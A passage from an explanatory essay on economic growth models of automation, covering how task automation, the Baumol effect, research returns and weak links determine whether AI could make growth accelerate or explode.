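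In Nakamura and Zeira's model, old tasks remain when new ones are added, which makes the balance harder to keep. Each time machines take over ten tasks, thirty new ones must appear to keep the automated share at a third. Their model also gives a reason why automation should depend on new tasks. When people have more tasks to do, fewer workers are available for each, so wages rise and more machines become worth buying. Without new tasks, wages could be too low for the next machine to be worth buying. But Nakamura and Zeira assume that labour's share of income never falls to zero, so they do not explain why it has been so stable.

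*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared eight decades of job titles with census records and found that most Americans now work in specialties that appeared after 1940. More recent work by the same team, summarized in the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, finds that 18 percent of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. Such jobs pay better because few people yet have the expertise. Among existing occupations, *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Schmidt and Seegmiller, 2025) found that technological progress during the twentieth century consistently raised demand for those that paid more and required more education.

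None of this shows that new tasks arrived at the rate the theory requires. Korinek and Suh argued that a new job title may also describe a new mix of old tasks.

### How automated goods lose their weight

Aghion and colleagues instead drop the assumption that every task takes a fixed share of spending. They build on the Baumol effect, in which industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy while those with slower growth, including many services, expand.

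Their model therefore makes tasks complements, by combining them with a CES function in which ρ is below zero. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks and people do the rest, with capital and labour each spread evenly over their own tasks. If ρ is −1, which makes the elasticity of substitution one half, output is:

Y = A / [β² / K + (1 − β)² / L]

Capital's share of income is the first term in the brackets divided by the sum of both terms. In the table, labour and A both equal 1, and all tasks together count as 1.

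| | Tasks automated | Capital | Capital per automated task | Labour per human task | Output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 20% |
| After more automation | 60% | 4 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 4 | 36% |
| After more investment | 60% | 9 | 15 | 2.5 | 5 | 20% |

Each automated task has 8 units of capital, while each human task has only 2 units of labour, so moving some human tasks to machines raises output. Capital's share of income jumps to 36 percent, then falls back to 20 percent as people invest and automated goods get cheaper. Through this Baumol effect, people end up with 80 percent of the income while doing 40 percent of the tasks.

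So automation and investment push capital's share in opposite directions:

capital's share / labour's share = [β / (1 − β)]² × L / K

The share can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which is faster. In Zeira's version, only the automated fraction matters, because goods keep their share of spending as they get cheaper.

### More effective labour, thinner capital

The same formula implies that when tasks are complements, automation has the same effect on output as an improvement in labour combined with a loss of capital. Aghion and colleagues call this surprising, because automation seems to be an improvement in capital.

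To see this, divide the formula into effective capital, K / β², and effective labour, L / (1 − β)². When automation rises from 50 to 60 percent, the multiplier on labour rises from 4 to 6.25 and the multiplier on capital falls from 4 to 2.8. The same workers, no better at any task than before, now concentrate on fewer tasks, so each of those bottleneck tasks gets more labour, while the same machines have to cover more tasks. If tasks were substitutes, the two effects would be reversed.

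In the Solow model, growth can stay steady, with constant income shares, if technology keeps making labour more effective, which automation can do.

### Two percent growth from automation alone

If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the human fraction, 1 − β, shrinks at that rate. Because the formula squares this fraction, labour becomes 2 percent more effective every year. The multiplier on capital falls and levels off at 1. With a constant workforce and no other technical progress, output growth settles at 2 percent a year. For other elasticities below one, long-run growth is the automation rate divided by (1 − elasticity), provided automation is not too fast.

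With ρ at −1, capital's share settles at the growth rate plus the rate at which capital wears out, divided by the saving rate. If people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, as in the earlier Solow example, capital's share is (2 + 5)/20, or 35 percent. An economy that starts with no automation develops roughly as follows.

| Years elapsed | Tasks people still do | Capital share | Growth per year |
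|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 14% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 14% | 26% | 1.9% |
| 300 | 5% | 31% | 1.9% |
| 400 | 2% | 34% | 2.0% |

People lose nearly all their tasks over four centuries, but growth hardly changes. They still receive about two thirds of income at the end, because the few tasks left to them are essential and account for most spending.

The growth column fits the American record much better than the capital column does. Kaldor observed that capital's share of income stayed stable, but in the table it nearly doubles between the hundredth and the two-hundredth year. With a third of tasks automated, as Jones and Tonetti estimate for 1950, capital would receive only about 4 percent of income in the simple model, but it actually received 35 percent. That model treats all automated tasks alike, and Jones and Tonetti match the record by letting machines be much better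 at some tasks than at others.

### What the balance requires

Aghion and colleagues acknowledge how special this case is. It requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, so machines never get better at tasks they already do. That is unrealistic. In farming, for example, the plough gave way to the tractor, the combine harvester and satellite guidance. Once machines also improve, growth, capital's share or both will generally rise over time.

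As an exception, growth can stay balanced if two effects on capital's share cancel exactly. Better machines lower the share by making their products cheaper, while automation raises it. Aghion and colleagues thought this coincidence unlikely at first sight, but suggested that economic incentives might produce something close to it. According to Jones and Tonetti, this kind of balance emerges long before automation is complete in a 2024 model by Benjamin Jones and X. Liu.

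Automation must also be slow enough. The next table keeps the same saving and wear.

| Human tasks automated per year | Long-run growth | Long-run capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 10% | 75% |
| 7.5% | 15% | 100% |
| 10% | 15% | 100% |

Above 7.5 percent a year, human tasks no longer limit output. Growth then depends on how fast people can build machines, and saving limits that rate to 15 percent a year. Labour's share of income falls towards zero. Aghion and colleagues credit Restrepo with working out this case. So workers may end up with almost none of the income, even if tasks are complements and people always have something left to do.

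Aghion and colleagues assume the pace of automation in their model, and say that economists do not yet know enough to explain it. They also try a version in which thirty years of automation alternate with thirty years without it, while technology as a whole improves by 0.4 percent a year. About ten years into one of the pauses, capital's share is still high but growth is slow, which resembles the United States in recent years. They call the resemblance superficial, and it is weak evidence for such cycles because they chose the timing themselves.

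### Why complements do not rule out acceleration

An elasticity below one keeps growth under control only if the list of human tasks stays fixed. In that case, more machines make automated goods cheaper, the Baumol effect shrinks their share of spending, and the human tasks limit output. If machines keep taking over those tasks, that limit rises.

Aghion and colleagues give a clear example. They let technology improve and choose the pace of automation that keeps capital's share exactly constant. The growth rates are then related by:

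growth of output = growth of A + β × growth of capital

If output and capital grow at about the same rate, this becomes g / (1 − β), which is Zeira's formula except that β is now the automated fraction of tasks and no longer equals capital's share. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, growth is about 2 percent when machines do half the tasks, 4 percent when they do three quarters and 10 percent when they do nine tenths. Capital's share could be one third in all three cases. In a simulation with 2 percent technical progress, Aghion and colleagues hold the share constant for 150 years while growth rises faster and faster.

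A stable capital share is therefore poor evidence that automation cannot speed up growth. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, such as those Nordhaus reviewed, also combine two responses to rising wages, because firms both change how much they spend on each task and automate some tasks. Jones and Tonetti point out that the measured elasticity must then be higher than the elasticity between tasks. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, since recent estimates for capital and labour are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

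The share of income that goes to computers supports a low value. In American private business, it rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of output during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although firms now use far more computing power.

### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti have made the most direct attempt to measure this. Between 1950 and 2023, total factor productivity in private business grew 1.2 percent a year. (The 2.0 points in Jones's earlier breakdown also count the extra capital that better technology leads firms to buy.) When they split productivity growth between the two inputs, effective labour per worker grew 2.3 percent a year and the effectiveness of capital fell 1.0 percent a year. The task model predicts such a fall even if machines did not get worse, because automation spreads capital over more tasks.

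Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines replaced people in 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.3, this raises the effectiveness of labour by 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percent, a year, slightly more than the whole measured increase. That leaves almost nothing to be explained by people getting better at their own tasks or by other kinds of progress. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible, since a graduate today without a computer would probably be little better at inverting a matrix or writing an essay than a graduate in 1950.

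The rest of productivity growth must come from better machines. Capital receives only about a third of income, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce that growth.

Replacing a worker with a machine brings no immediate gain, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine's advantage over a worker at that task grows. At 3.6 points a year, that advantage doubles in about 19 years.

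Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share fell almost to zero, and further improvements would have added little to growth. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. This suggests a good explanation for steady growth. Older automated tasks contribute less and less as they get cheaper, and new automation has roughly made up the loss.

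### How reliable are the estimates?

Jones and Tonetti estimated the automation rate by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines did each one in different years. The results for machines depend heavily on these judgments. If the true rate were half as high, the lower bound on the machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the main finding would no longer have firm support.

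The results also depend on the elasticity. At 0.1, stopping automation in 1950 would have removed at least 57 percent of productivity growth. At 0.5 the figure is 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They describe the March 2026 version as preliminary, and in January they had put the machines' lead, defined slightly differently, at 5 points or more.

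Comparing industries gives a less tidy picture.

| Sector | Period | Human tasks automated per year | Productivity growth per year | Minimum loss if automation had stopped at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 12.8% | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 57% |
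| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 50% |
| Publishing, including software | 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 50% |

Publishing and software automated tasks twice as fast as retail but had nearly the same productivity growth. This is possible in the model because productivity also depends on how quickly machines improve after they take over a task. The number of tasks an industry automates is therefore a poor guide to its growth.

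The estimates at least agree with other evidence that automation has been gradual. The rate for private business has been fairly stable since 1950 and has slowed a little since 2000. Around the time of the 2020 presidential campaign, Hanson and Keller Scholl looked for a change in the amount or kind of automation across American jobs and found no sign of a revolution up to then (Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *No Recent Automation Revolution*). Both results mostly cover the years before today's AI systems.

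### Can both explanations be right?

In their simplest forms, the two explanations for steady growth make opposite assumptions about whether tasks are substitutes or complements. Nakamura and Zeira show that firms will adopt new tasks only if tasks are substitutes. If every task is essential, a new task only adds another bottleneck, so firms won't adopt it. The Baumol effect, by contrast, requires tasks to be complements.

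Jones and Tonetti avoid the conflict by keeping the list of tasks fixed and treating inventions as new ways to do old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a guided tractor. This assumption suits farming better than it suits an economy in which most people work in specialties that did not exist in 1940. It also affects the measurements, because ChatGPT could list only tasks that people already did in 1950.

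A more natural solution is to treat products as substitutes and the tasks needed to make each product as complements. A new product then adds to what people can buy and brings new tasks, each still essential to making it. Jones and Tonetti explored such a model and found it much more complicated, but it gave many of the same predictions.

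## Under what conditions does automation make growth explode?

The task models so far let machines make goods but say little about who discovers new technology. Aghion and colleagues let machines do research too, and work through four examples in which growth explodes. They start from an idea production function, a formula for the new technology that people and machines find each year:

new technology = research input × A^φ

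A is the existing level of technology, and φ has the same role as in Roodman's model. If φ is zero, a constant research effort adds the same amount of technology every year. It adds more each year if φ is above zero, and less if φ is below zero.

### Machines make all the goods

In the first example, machines take over every task in production while technology improves at a given rate g. Labour drops out of the formula and output is A × K. If people save a fraction s of output and capital never wears out:

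growth of output = g + s × A

Suppose g is 2 percent and s × A starts at 3 percent. Growth then starts at 5 percent and rises to about 10 percent after 50 years and about 24 percent after a century. It passes Nordhaus's threshold after about 90 years, in a Type I explosion like the one in his model. Wear on capital slows the explosion but doesn't prevent it. If 5 percent of capital wore out each year, growth would start at zero and still reach 19 percent after a century.

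### Machines do all the research

The second example reverses the roles. People make the goods, so output is A × L, and machines do all the research, so the research input is K. Better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output in capital, and the extra capital speeds up research, which improves technology further. With a constant population, output becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is above zero.

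The proof multiplies the growth rates of technology, A, and capital, K. In suitable units, and if capital doesn't wear out, technology grows at K / A^(1−φ) and capital grows at A / K. K cancels, so their product is A^φ. Technology eventually grows faster than capital, so the square of its growth rate must then exceed A^φ, and the growth rate itself must exceed A^(φ/2). With φ at 0.5, this lower limit doubles each time technology increases 16-fold. Growth at the lower limit would follow the hyperbolic equation again, and the actual growth rate is higher.

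If φ is exactly zero, growth settles at a constant rate. If φ is below zero, growth fades, even though machines do all the research.

### Machines do some of both

The third example does not need full automation anywhere. Both formulas are Cobb-Douglas:

Y = A^a × K^α × L^(1−α)

new technology = K^b × S^λ × A^φ

Here α is the fraction of production tasks that machines do, and b is the fraction of research tasks. S is the number of researchers, which stays constant, λ measures how much more they discover when there are more of them, and a is the effect of technology on output. For φ below one, growth explodes if:

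[a / (1 − α)] × [b / (1 − φ)] > 1

The first bracket shows how much capital people eventually add when technology improves by 1 percent. If a is 1 and α is 0.4, output rises by 1 percent at once. Some of the extra output becomes capital, which raises output again, and capital ends up 1.67 percent higher. The second bracket shows how much each percent of extra capital eventually improves technology. If φ is zero and machines do 60 percent of research tasks (b = 0.6), it adds 0.6 percent. The original 1 percent improvement in technology therefore leads to a further improvement of 1.67 × 0.6, or 1 percent, and growth can continue at a steady rate. If machines do half of the research tasks, the further improvement is 0.83 percent and the feedback fades. If they do 70 percent, it is 1.17 percent and growth explodes.

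Aghion and colleagues give an example where α, b and φ are all one half. Growth then explodes if a exceeds one half, even though people still do half the tasks in both production and research.

After an economy passes the threshold, growth can take centuries to explode, and several generations could go by before anyone notices a change. In the 70 percent case, technology's growth rate rises only in proportion to A to the power of about 0.17, according to a formula from Trammell and Korinek that assumes capital keeps pace with output. If technology starts out growing at 1.2 percent a year, the recent American rate, output takes at least 500 years to become infinite. With all research automated, it takes at least 125 years.

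The example also needs an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. If tasks are complements, as the estimates in the previous section suggest, the tasks that people keep limit total output, and growth explodes only when machines do every task. Steady automation of research still speeds growth up. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, φ is −2 and λ is 1. Technology then grows by a third of a percent a year. If machines also take over 1 percent of the remaining research tasks each year, and the elasticity is one half, researchers become 2 percent more effective each year and technology grows by 1 percent a year. A single wave of automation would raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

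### A wrong step in the proof

The condition for the third example is correct, but Aghion and colleagues' published proof of it is invalid. Its last step combines several terms into a single power of A, and the result does not follow. Trammell found the mistake and supplied a valid proof, which Charles Jones credits in the margin of his annotated copy.

Jones suspected there was a shorter way and used the problem to test AI models. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found one in December 2025. Jones (2026) published it in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, remarking that he wished he had thought of it in 2017.

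The proof measures capital and technology in new units, k = K^(1−α) and x = A^(1−φ). In these units each quantity's own diminishing returns disappear. Leaving wear aside, the yearly change in k depends only on x, and the yearly change in x depends only on k:

change in k is proportional to x^n, where n = a / (1 − φ)

change in x is proportional to k^m, where m = b / (1 − α)

The left side of the explosion condition is n × m. Combining the two equations shows that x eventually grows each year by at least a constant times x^η, where η = m(n + 1)/(m + 1). Wear subtracts only an amount proportional to k, which the growing x^n term eventually outweighs. If η is above one, which is true exactly when n × m is above one, x reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if a is 1 and the other three numbers are one half, then n is 2, m is 1 and η is 1.5.

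### An intelligence that improves itself

In the first three examples, any superintelligence is a by-product of automation. Many futurists instead expect an AI to improve itself first and then transform the economy. The fourth example therefore separates the technology of thinking from the technology of physical work. Thinking improves according to the hyperbolic equation, with an exponent B above zero, and becomes infinitely good at a finite date.

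Whether output follows depends on physical work. If production could do without it, output would explode too, but Aghion and colleagues consider that implausible. The other route is for the AI to invent better physical technology:

yearly gain in physical technology = intelligence^c × F(K, L)

F(K, L) stands for the capital and labour that go into the research. Aghion and colleagues write that physical technology will clearly explode as well if c is above zero. The yearly gain then becomes infinite, but if capital and labour are fixed and c is smaller than B, the total gain stays finite.

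Suppose, for example, that B is 0.5 and intelligence initially grows at 10 percent a year, so that it becomes infinite after 20 years. Physical technology starts at 1 and at first gains 0.02 a year. If c is 0.25, physical technology reaches only 1.8 by the time intelligence becomes infinite, compared with 1.4 if intelligence had never improved. If intelligence instead levelled off at a million times its starting level, physical technology would improve about 32 times as fast as at first. If c is 0.5 or more, physical technology would become infinite at the same time as intelligence, but a firm physical limit would prevent this for any value of c.

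### How much harder do ideas get to find?

Most of these conditions depend on φ, and the best-known evidence suggests that it is well below zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth from research with the number of researchers needed to produce it. Doubling computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

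In their 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues estimated the effective number of researchers in the whole American economy by dividing research spending by the wages of college graduates. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen somewhat. Growth per researcher has therefore dropped by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

Those totals could be misleading if each product was as easy to improve as ever but researchers had more and more products to work on. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at narrower areas. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. Among publicly traded firms, it took about 15 times as many researchers to produce the same growth as it had 30 years earlier. But on one of two measures, research on cotton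 yields became more productive, and so did cancer research until the mid-1980s.

They turn such figures into φ by dividing the yearly fall in growth per researcher by the yearly growth of technology, a ratio that equals 1 − φ. The draft's ratio for the whole economy is 3.4, so φ is −2.4. Trammell and Korinek's summary of the published version implies a φ of about −2. Roodman's estimate was similar, at −3.

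If all research is automated, growth explodes only if α is above 0.67 when φ is −2, or above 0.71 when φ is −2.4. Capital's share of American business output is at most about 0.47. So on these estimates, automating all research would not make growth explode if production stayed as automated as it is now.

A newer study disputes that ideas are the problem. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), 45 years of data on American firms show that patents per unit of research are rising, and that firms that patent more still become more productive by about as much as before. This is good evidence against a general shortage of patentable inventions. It does less to change the explosion condition, which depends on productivity. If patents multiply while productivity grows no faster, research is still becoming less effective at raising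 productivity. But the cause of that decline matters for what AI could do, since running out of discoveries would be harder to overcome than, say, slow adoption of new inventions.

### What machines might change

Estimates of φ describe human research, and part of the difficulty of making discoveries may come from human limits. As knowledge accumulates, people need longer to learn enough to add to it. An AI that could absorb far more knowledge might avoid this burden, but it would still face the problem that researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where AI may make the fishermen better without adding fish to the pond.

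Trammell and Korinek collect several reasons why machines might do better than past researchers:

- Human researchers exchange ideas slowly, while a larger budget could pay for one larger, closely connected AI system.
- Some discoveries combine existing ideas, and an AI could consider larger combinations than a person can.
- As research has expanded, the average researcher may have become less able. A laboratory could run many copies of its best AI instead.

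Ekerdt and Wu have measured the last of these. The returns to research are the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues' data imply returns of about one third. Ekerdt and Wu get about three fifths after removing the effect of the decline in researchers' average ability. Bloom and colleagues thought they had already allowed for this decline, because they measure research by spending and less able researchers earn less.

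The table shows the fraction of research that machines must do for growth to explode when a and λ both equal 1.

| Fraction of production automated (α) | Returns to research one third (φ = −2) | Returns three fifths (φ = −0.67) | Returns one (φ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | impossible | impossible | 67% |
| 50% | impossible | 83% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| 95% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

Automating production lowers the requirement so much because output can then be turned into more capital with little loss at each round. In the last row, machines do all the work and the remaining 5 percent goes to land and other natural resources, which is roughly the most they earn today. Even on the pessimistic estimate, growth still explodes if machines do 15 percent of research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) criticizes the argument that physical limits or fixed inputs would soon stop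 growth, because it is made without calculating how much acceleration those limits would still allow, which in this case is a great deal.

The table assumes Cobb-Douglas production. Trammell and Korinek find that if capital and labour are complements in production, automating research alone makes growth explode only when the returns to research exceed one. Neither estimate for the whole economy meets that condition.

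Automation can speed up growth greatly without making it explode. Suppose AI suddenly raised research effort tenfold and effort then stayed constant, with φ at −2. Technology growth would jump from 1.2 to 12 percent a year, and people living through the first few years could easily mistake this for the start of a singularity. But growth would fall to about 6 percent after three years and return to 1.2 percent after 25. By then technology would be 2.2 times its starting level, compared with 1.35 times at the old rate.

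Even that burst depends on ten times as much research making ten times as many discoveries at once. The data do not settle whether it would, because economists can estimate only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ from them. Both could be close to zero, in which case ideas would not be getting harder to find, but extra researchers would add almost nothing, perhaps because each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before. Research would then have a maximum speed that could not be raised just by adding machines. Machines might still raise it by working together better than people do, but Trammell and Korinek say that economists can only speculate about this.

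### Software and chips

Some industries have much higher returns to research than the economy as a whole. The number of chip researchers has grown only about a fifth as fast as chips have improved, so Trammell and Korinek put returns there at about five. In AI software, the computing power needed for a given ability has halved roughly every year, which means efficiency has doubled, while the number of researchers has grown a little more slowly. Returns there also seem to be above one.

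These two industries produce the inputs to automated research. If software becomes 1 percent more efficient, the same chips can run 1 percent more virtual researchers. With returns of 1.2, those researchers eventually make software another 1.2 percent more efficient, and the next round adds 1.44 percent. Software efficiency could therefore explode without new chips. With returns of 0.8, each round would be smaller than the last, and the total gain would level off at about 5 percent.

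*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another. Higher output also funds more research, which adds a second, economic feedback loop. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives the example of AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks in every sector. Adding AI workers then raises output both directly and through the research they do.

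Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. By contrast, Jones and Tonetti find that growth accelerates remarkably slowly in a model where weak links hold back output.

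The six-year figure assumes full automation of software research and is sensitive to the returns to that research. These returns are hard to measure because AI laboratories bought far more computing power while their software was improving. If their progress came partly from larger experiments, extra virtual researchers who had to share the same computers would achieve less than estimated.

The need to learn from the real world could also limit growth. AI systems learned a great deal from the text on the internet, but further progress may need records of what people learn at work, which accumulate only as fast as the economy produces them. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model automation that runs on such data. Data make machines better at the tasks they already do and help them take over new ones. Even when the economy heads towards full automation, machines take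 over the last tasks slowly. But if people can also accumulate capital, growth explodes while long-run wages stagnate. So dependence on data does not rule out explosive growth, at least when more output also produces more data.

### Would anyone pay for faster invention?

Growth can also fail to explode if invention becomes unprofitable. A new product often takes the market from an older one, which economists call creative destruction. Suppose an invention costs $5 million and earns $1 million a year until a better one replaces it. Ignoring interest, it earns $10 million if it lasts ten years, but only $1 million if AI helps a rival replace it after one. Firms would then cut back on research until inventions again lasted at least the five years needed to recover their cost.

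Many growth models contain this brake. According to Trammell and Korinek, some treat capital as the only input to research, as if machines did all of it, and still produce steady growth.

Aghion and colleagues go further in an appendix where each invention takes two steps. First a new general technology arrives, then people design a product that uses it. Aghion and colleagues conclude that if AI made the first step instantaneous, inventions would follow one another so closely that human research would earn nothing. People would stop doing it, and growth would fall to zero.

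Their equations seem to support a weaker result, that faster AI reduces the incentive to do research but does not remove it. In the model, an old product keeps its market until people finish designing the next one, however early the new technology arrives. If people stopped doing research, nothing would replace the current product, so a successful invention would earn money indefinitely and research would be profitable again. When the first step takes no time, the equations reduce to the standard model at the start of the appendix, in which growth is steady.

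AI could also weaken the incentive to invent by making inventions easy to copy. Aghion and colleagues suggest that inventors might then keep their discoveries secret instead of patenting them, which would leave other researchers less to build on. But they note that slightly more copying can encourage invention in industries with little competition, because firms try to stay ahead.

All of this assumes that research is expensive and that only private profit pays for it. Governments could fund research that no firm would. And if machines could do both steps of an invention at almost no cost, even a few weeks of profit might pay for the next.

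## How far do the tasks that are hardest to improve hold growth back?

Even if machines did all the research, growth might still be limited by a task that nobody can improve much. Aghion and colleagues raise this objection to their own examples of explosive growth. They argue that when tasks are complements, output depends less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

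Computing has improved far more than electricity generation. The fastest supercomputer of 2016 did about 180 billion times as many operations a second as Colossus, a British code-breaking machine from 1943. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and physics limits how much further they can improve. Carnot's theorem sets the maximum fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work. With steam at 600°C and cooling water at 27°C, that maximum is about 66 percent. A plant that already converts 40 percent could therefore produce at most 1.6 times as much electricity from the same fuel, however intelligent its designer.

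But people can also get more electricity by building more power plants. A task that is hard to improve holds growth back much less if machines can do it and people can keep adding machines.

### How large is the limit?

Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and leaves the rest as they are. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, output is:

Y = 1 / (a/X + b/Z)

X is the amount of work done in the improving tasks, Z is the amount done in the others, and a and b are constants. Each term's fraction of the sum in brackets is that group's share of costs, and s is the share for the improving tasks. If X becomes infinite, its term disappears and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

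This leaves Z unchanged, but it frees the people and equipment that used to do the first group of tasks, which made up a fraction s of all inputs. If they can do the remaining work as well as those already doing it, Z also rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s)² in total.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if freed inputs stay idle | Output if freed inputs move |
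|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| One third | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| One half | 2 times | 4 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |

Most of the gain in output comes from the first improvements to a group of tasks. If those tasks make up half of costs and freed inputs stay idle, a tenfold improvement in them raises output by 82 percent, and an infinite improvement raises it by 100 percent.

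For another elasticity σ below one, the exponents 1 and 2 become σ/(1 − σ) and 1/(1 − σ). According to Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, replacing all cognitive labour, or half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by only 19 percent. That matches the formula for idle inputs with an elasticity of 0.2, which assumes that the replaced programmers, lawyers and accountants find nothing else useful to do. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, GDP would rise by 138 percent.

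Epoch AI's simulation model, *GATE* (2025), offers users two extremes for labour: displaced workers either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good. Neither is realistic, since a lawyer can retrain as an electrician, but retraining takes time.

### If machines take over the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti consider three possible endings. In the first, people always do some of the tasks, perhaps 5 percent. Output can still become many times larger, but labour's share of income approaches 100 percent, and growth falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5 percent a year.

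In the second, machines eventually do everything, so labour drops out of the formula and growth explodes. In the third, the fraction of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth may explode or settle down, depending on how quickly machines improve at the last tasks.

Past automation gives very little evidence about which ending is right, because the three paths look the same for about 75 years in the simulation based on past trends.

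### The case for a slow acceleration

Jones thinks automating intelligence could well raise growth but expects weak links to delay most of the gain. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In a May 2026 talk, Jones also used radiologists as an example. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

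His simulations with Tonetti contain a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The main assumptions are an elasticity between tasks of 0.3, a φ of −2, population growth of 1 percent a year, and investment of 20 percent of output. In one version, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in American business since 1950. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points across the whole economy, as in the computer industry.

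| Simulation | March 2026 draft | Jones's May 2026 talk |
|---|---|---|
| Past pattern: income in 2060, compared with constant growth | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| Computer industry everywhere: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Computer industry everywhere: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the first figure at 19 percent. In the March version of the computer scenario, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But that simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate, so its dates are already too early. They are more useful as a guide to how long an explosion would take once such rapid automation began.

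The slow scenario is less tame in the long run than it looks. Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback in a number, Φ: if total output rises by 1 percent, the extra research eventually raises output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. If it is below one and the human fraction of tasks shrinks towards zero, long-run growth per person is:

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

Past trends give a Φ of 0.95, which implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. A Φ of 0.9 would give 9 percent, and a Φ above one would give explosive growth, so small errors in the data could change the result greatly. If population stopped growing, long-run growth would fall to zero for any Φ below one.

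In the computer scenario, Φ is 2.06. The simple hyperbolic formula, with B equal to Φ − 1, would reach infinity in 23 years. The simulation takes about 40 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links.

### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous maximum by at least 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth are about even this century. They report that Tom Davidson, in a 2021 review of growth models, tentatively put the probability at 30 percent, assuming people develop sufficiently advanced AI. The estimates differ by more than the apparent 20 percentage points, because only Davidson's assumes that such AI is developed. If the chance of developing it were 80 percent, Erdil and Besiroglu's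 even odds would imply a probability of about 63 percent once it existed.

In one of their arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu derive fast growth without better technology or increasing returns, from people saving part of their output and spending it on digital workers and other capital. A digital worker needs about $15,000 of computing hardware, if AI software is as efficient as the brain and a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. With hardware at that price, growth exceeds 30 percent if people save at least 20 percent of output, which is an ordinary rate.

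The required saving depends heavily on the cost of a digital worker. If a brain performs ten times as many operations as assumed, as some estimates suggest, people would have to save everything they produced. If computing became ten times cheaper, they would have to save only 4 percent of what they produced. The calculation also leaves out wear, a serious omission because the chips last only a few years. It leaves out the cost of a body for physical work too. A robot body that brought the total cost of a worker to $75,000 would raise the required saving to about 62 percent.

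They also argue that if automation happens quickly, growth can be very fast for a while, even if weak links limit the total gain. The fourfold gain in the first table would mean growth of 32 percent a year if it took five years, but 4.7 percent if it took thirty.

*GATE* combines many of these mechanisms. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks and puts more digital workers on each one. The resulting output funds further investment. Users can change how strongly tasks complement one another, how costly it is to expand capital quickly, and how much computing full automation requires, so the model produces many possible paths instead of one forecast. Its basic version may overstate investment, because a planner with perfect foresight decides everything for the benefit of consumers. Optional settings add uncertainty and investors who ignore benefits to others. The model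 may also understate growth, because it leaves out all technical progress unrelated to AI.

### Can robots remove the physical bottlenecks?

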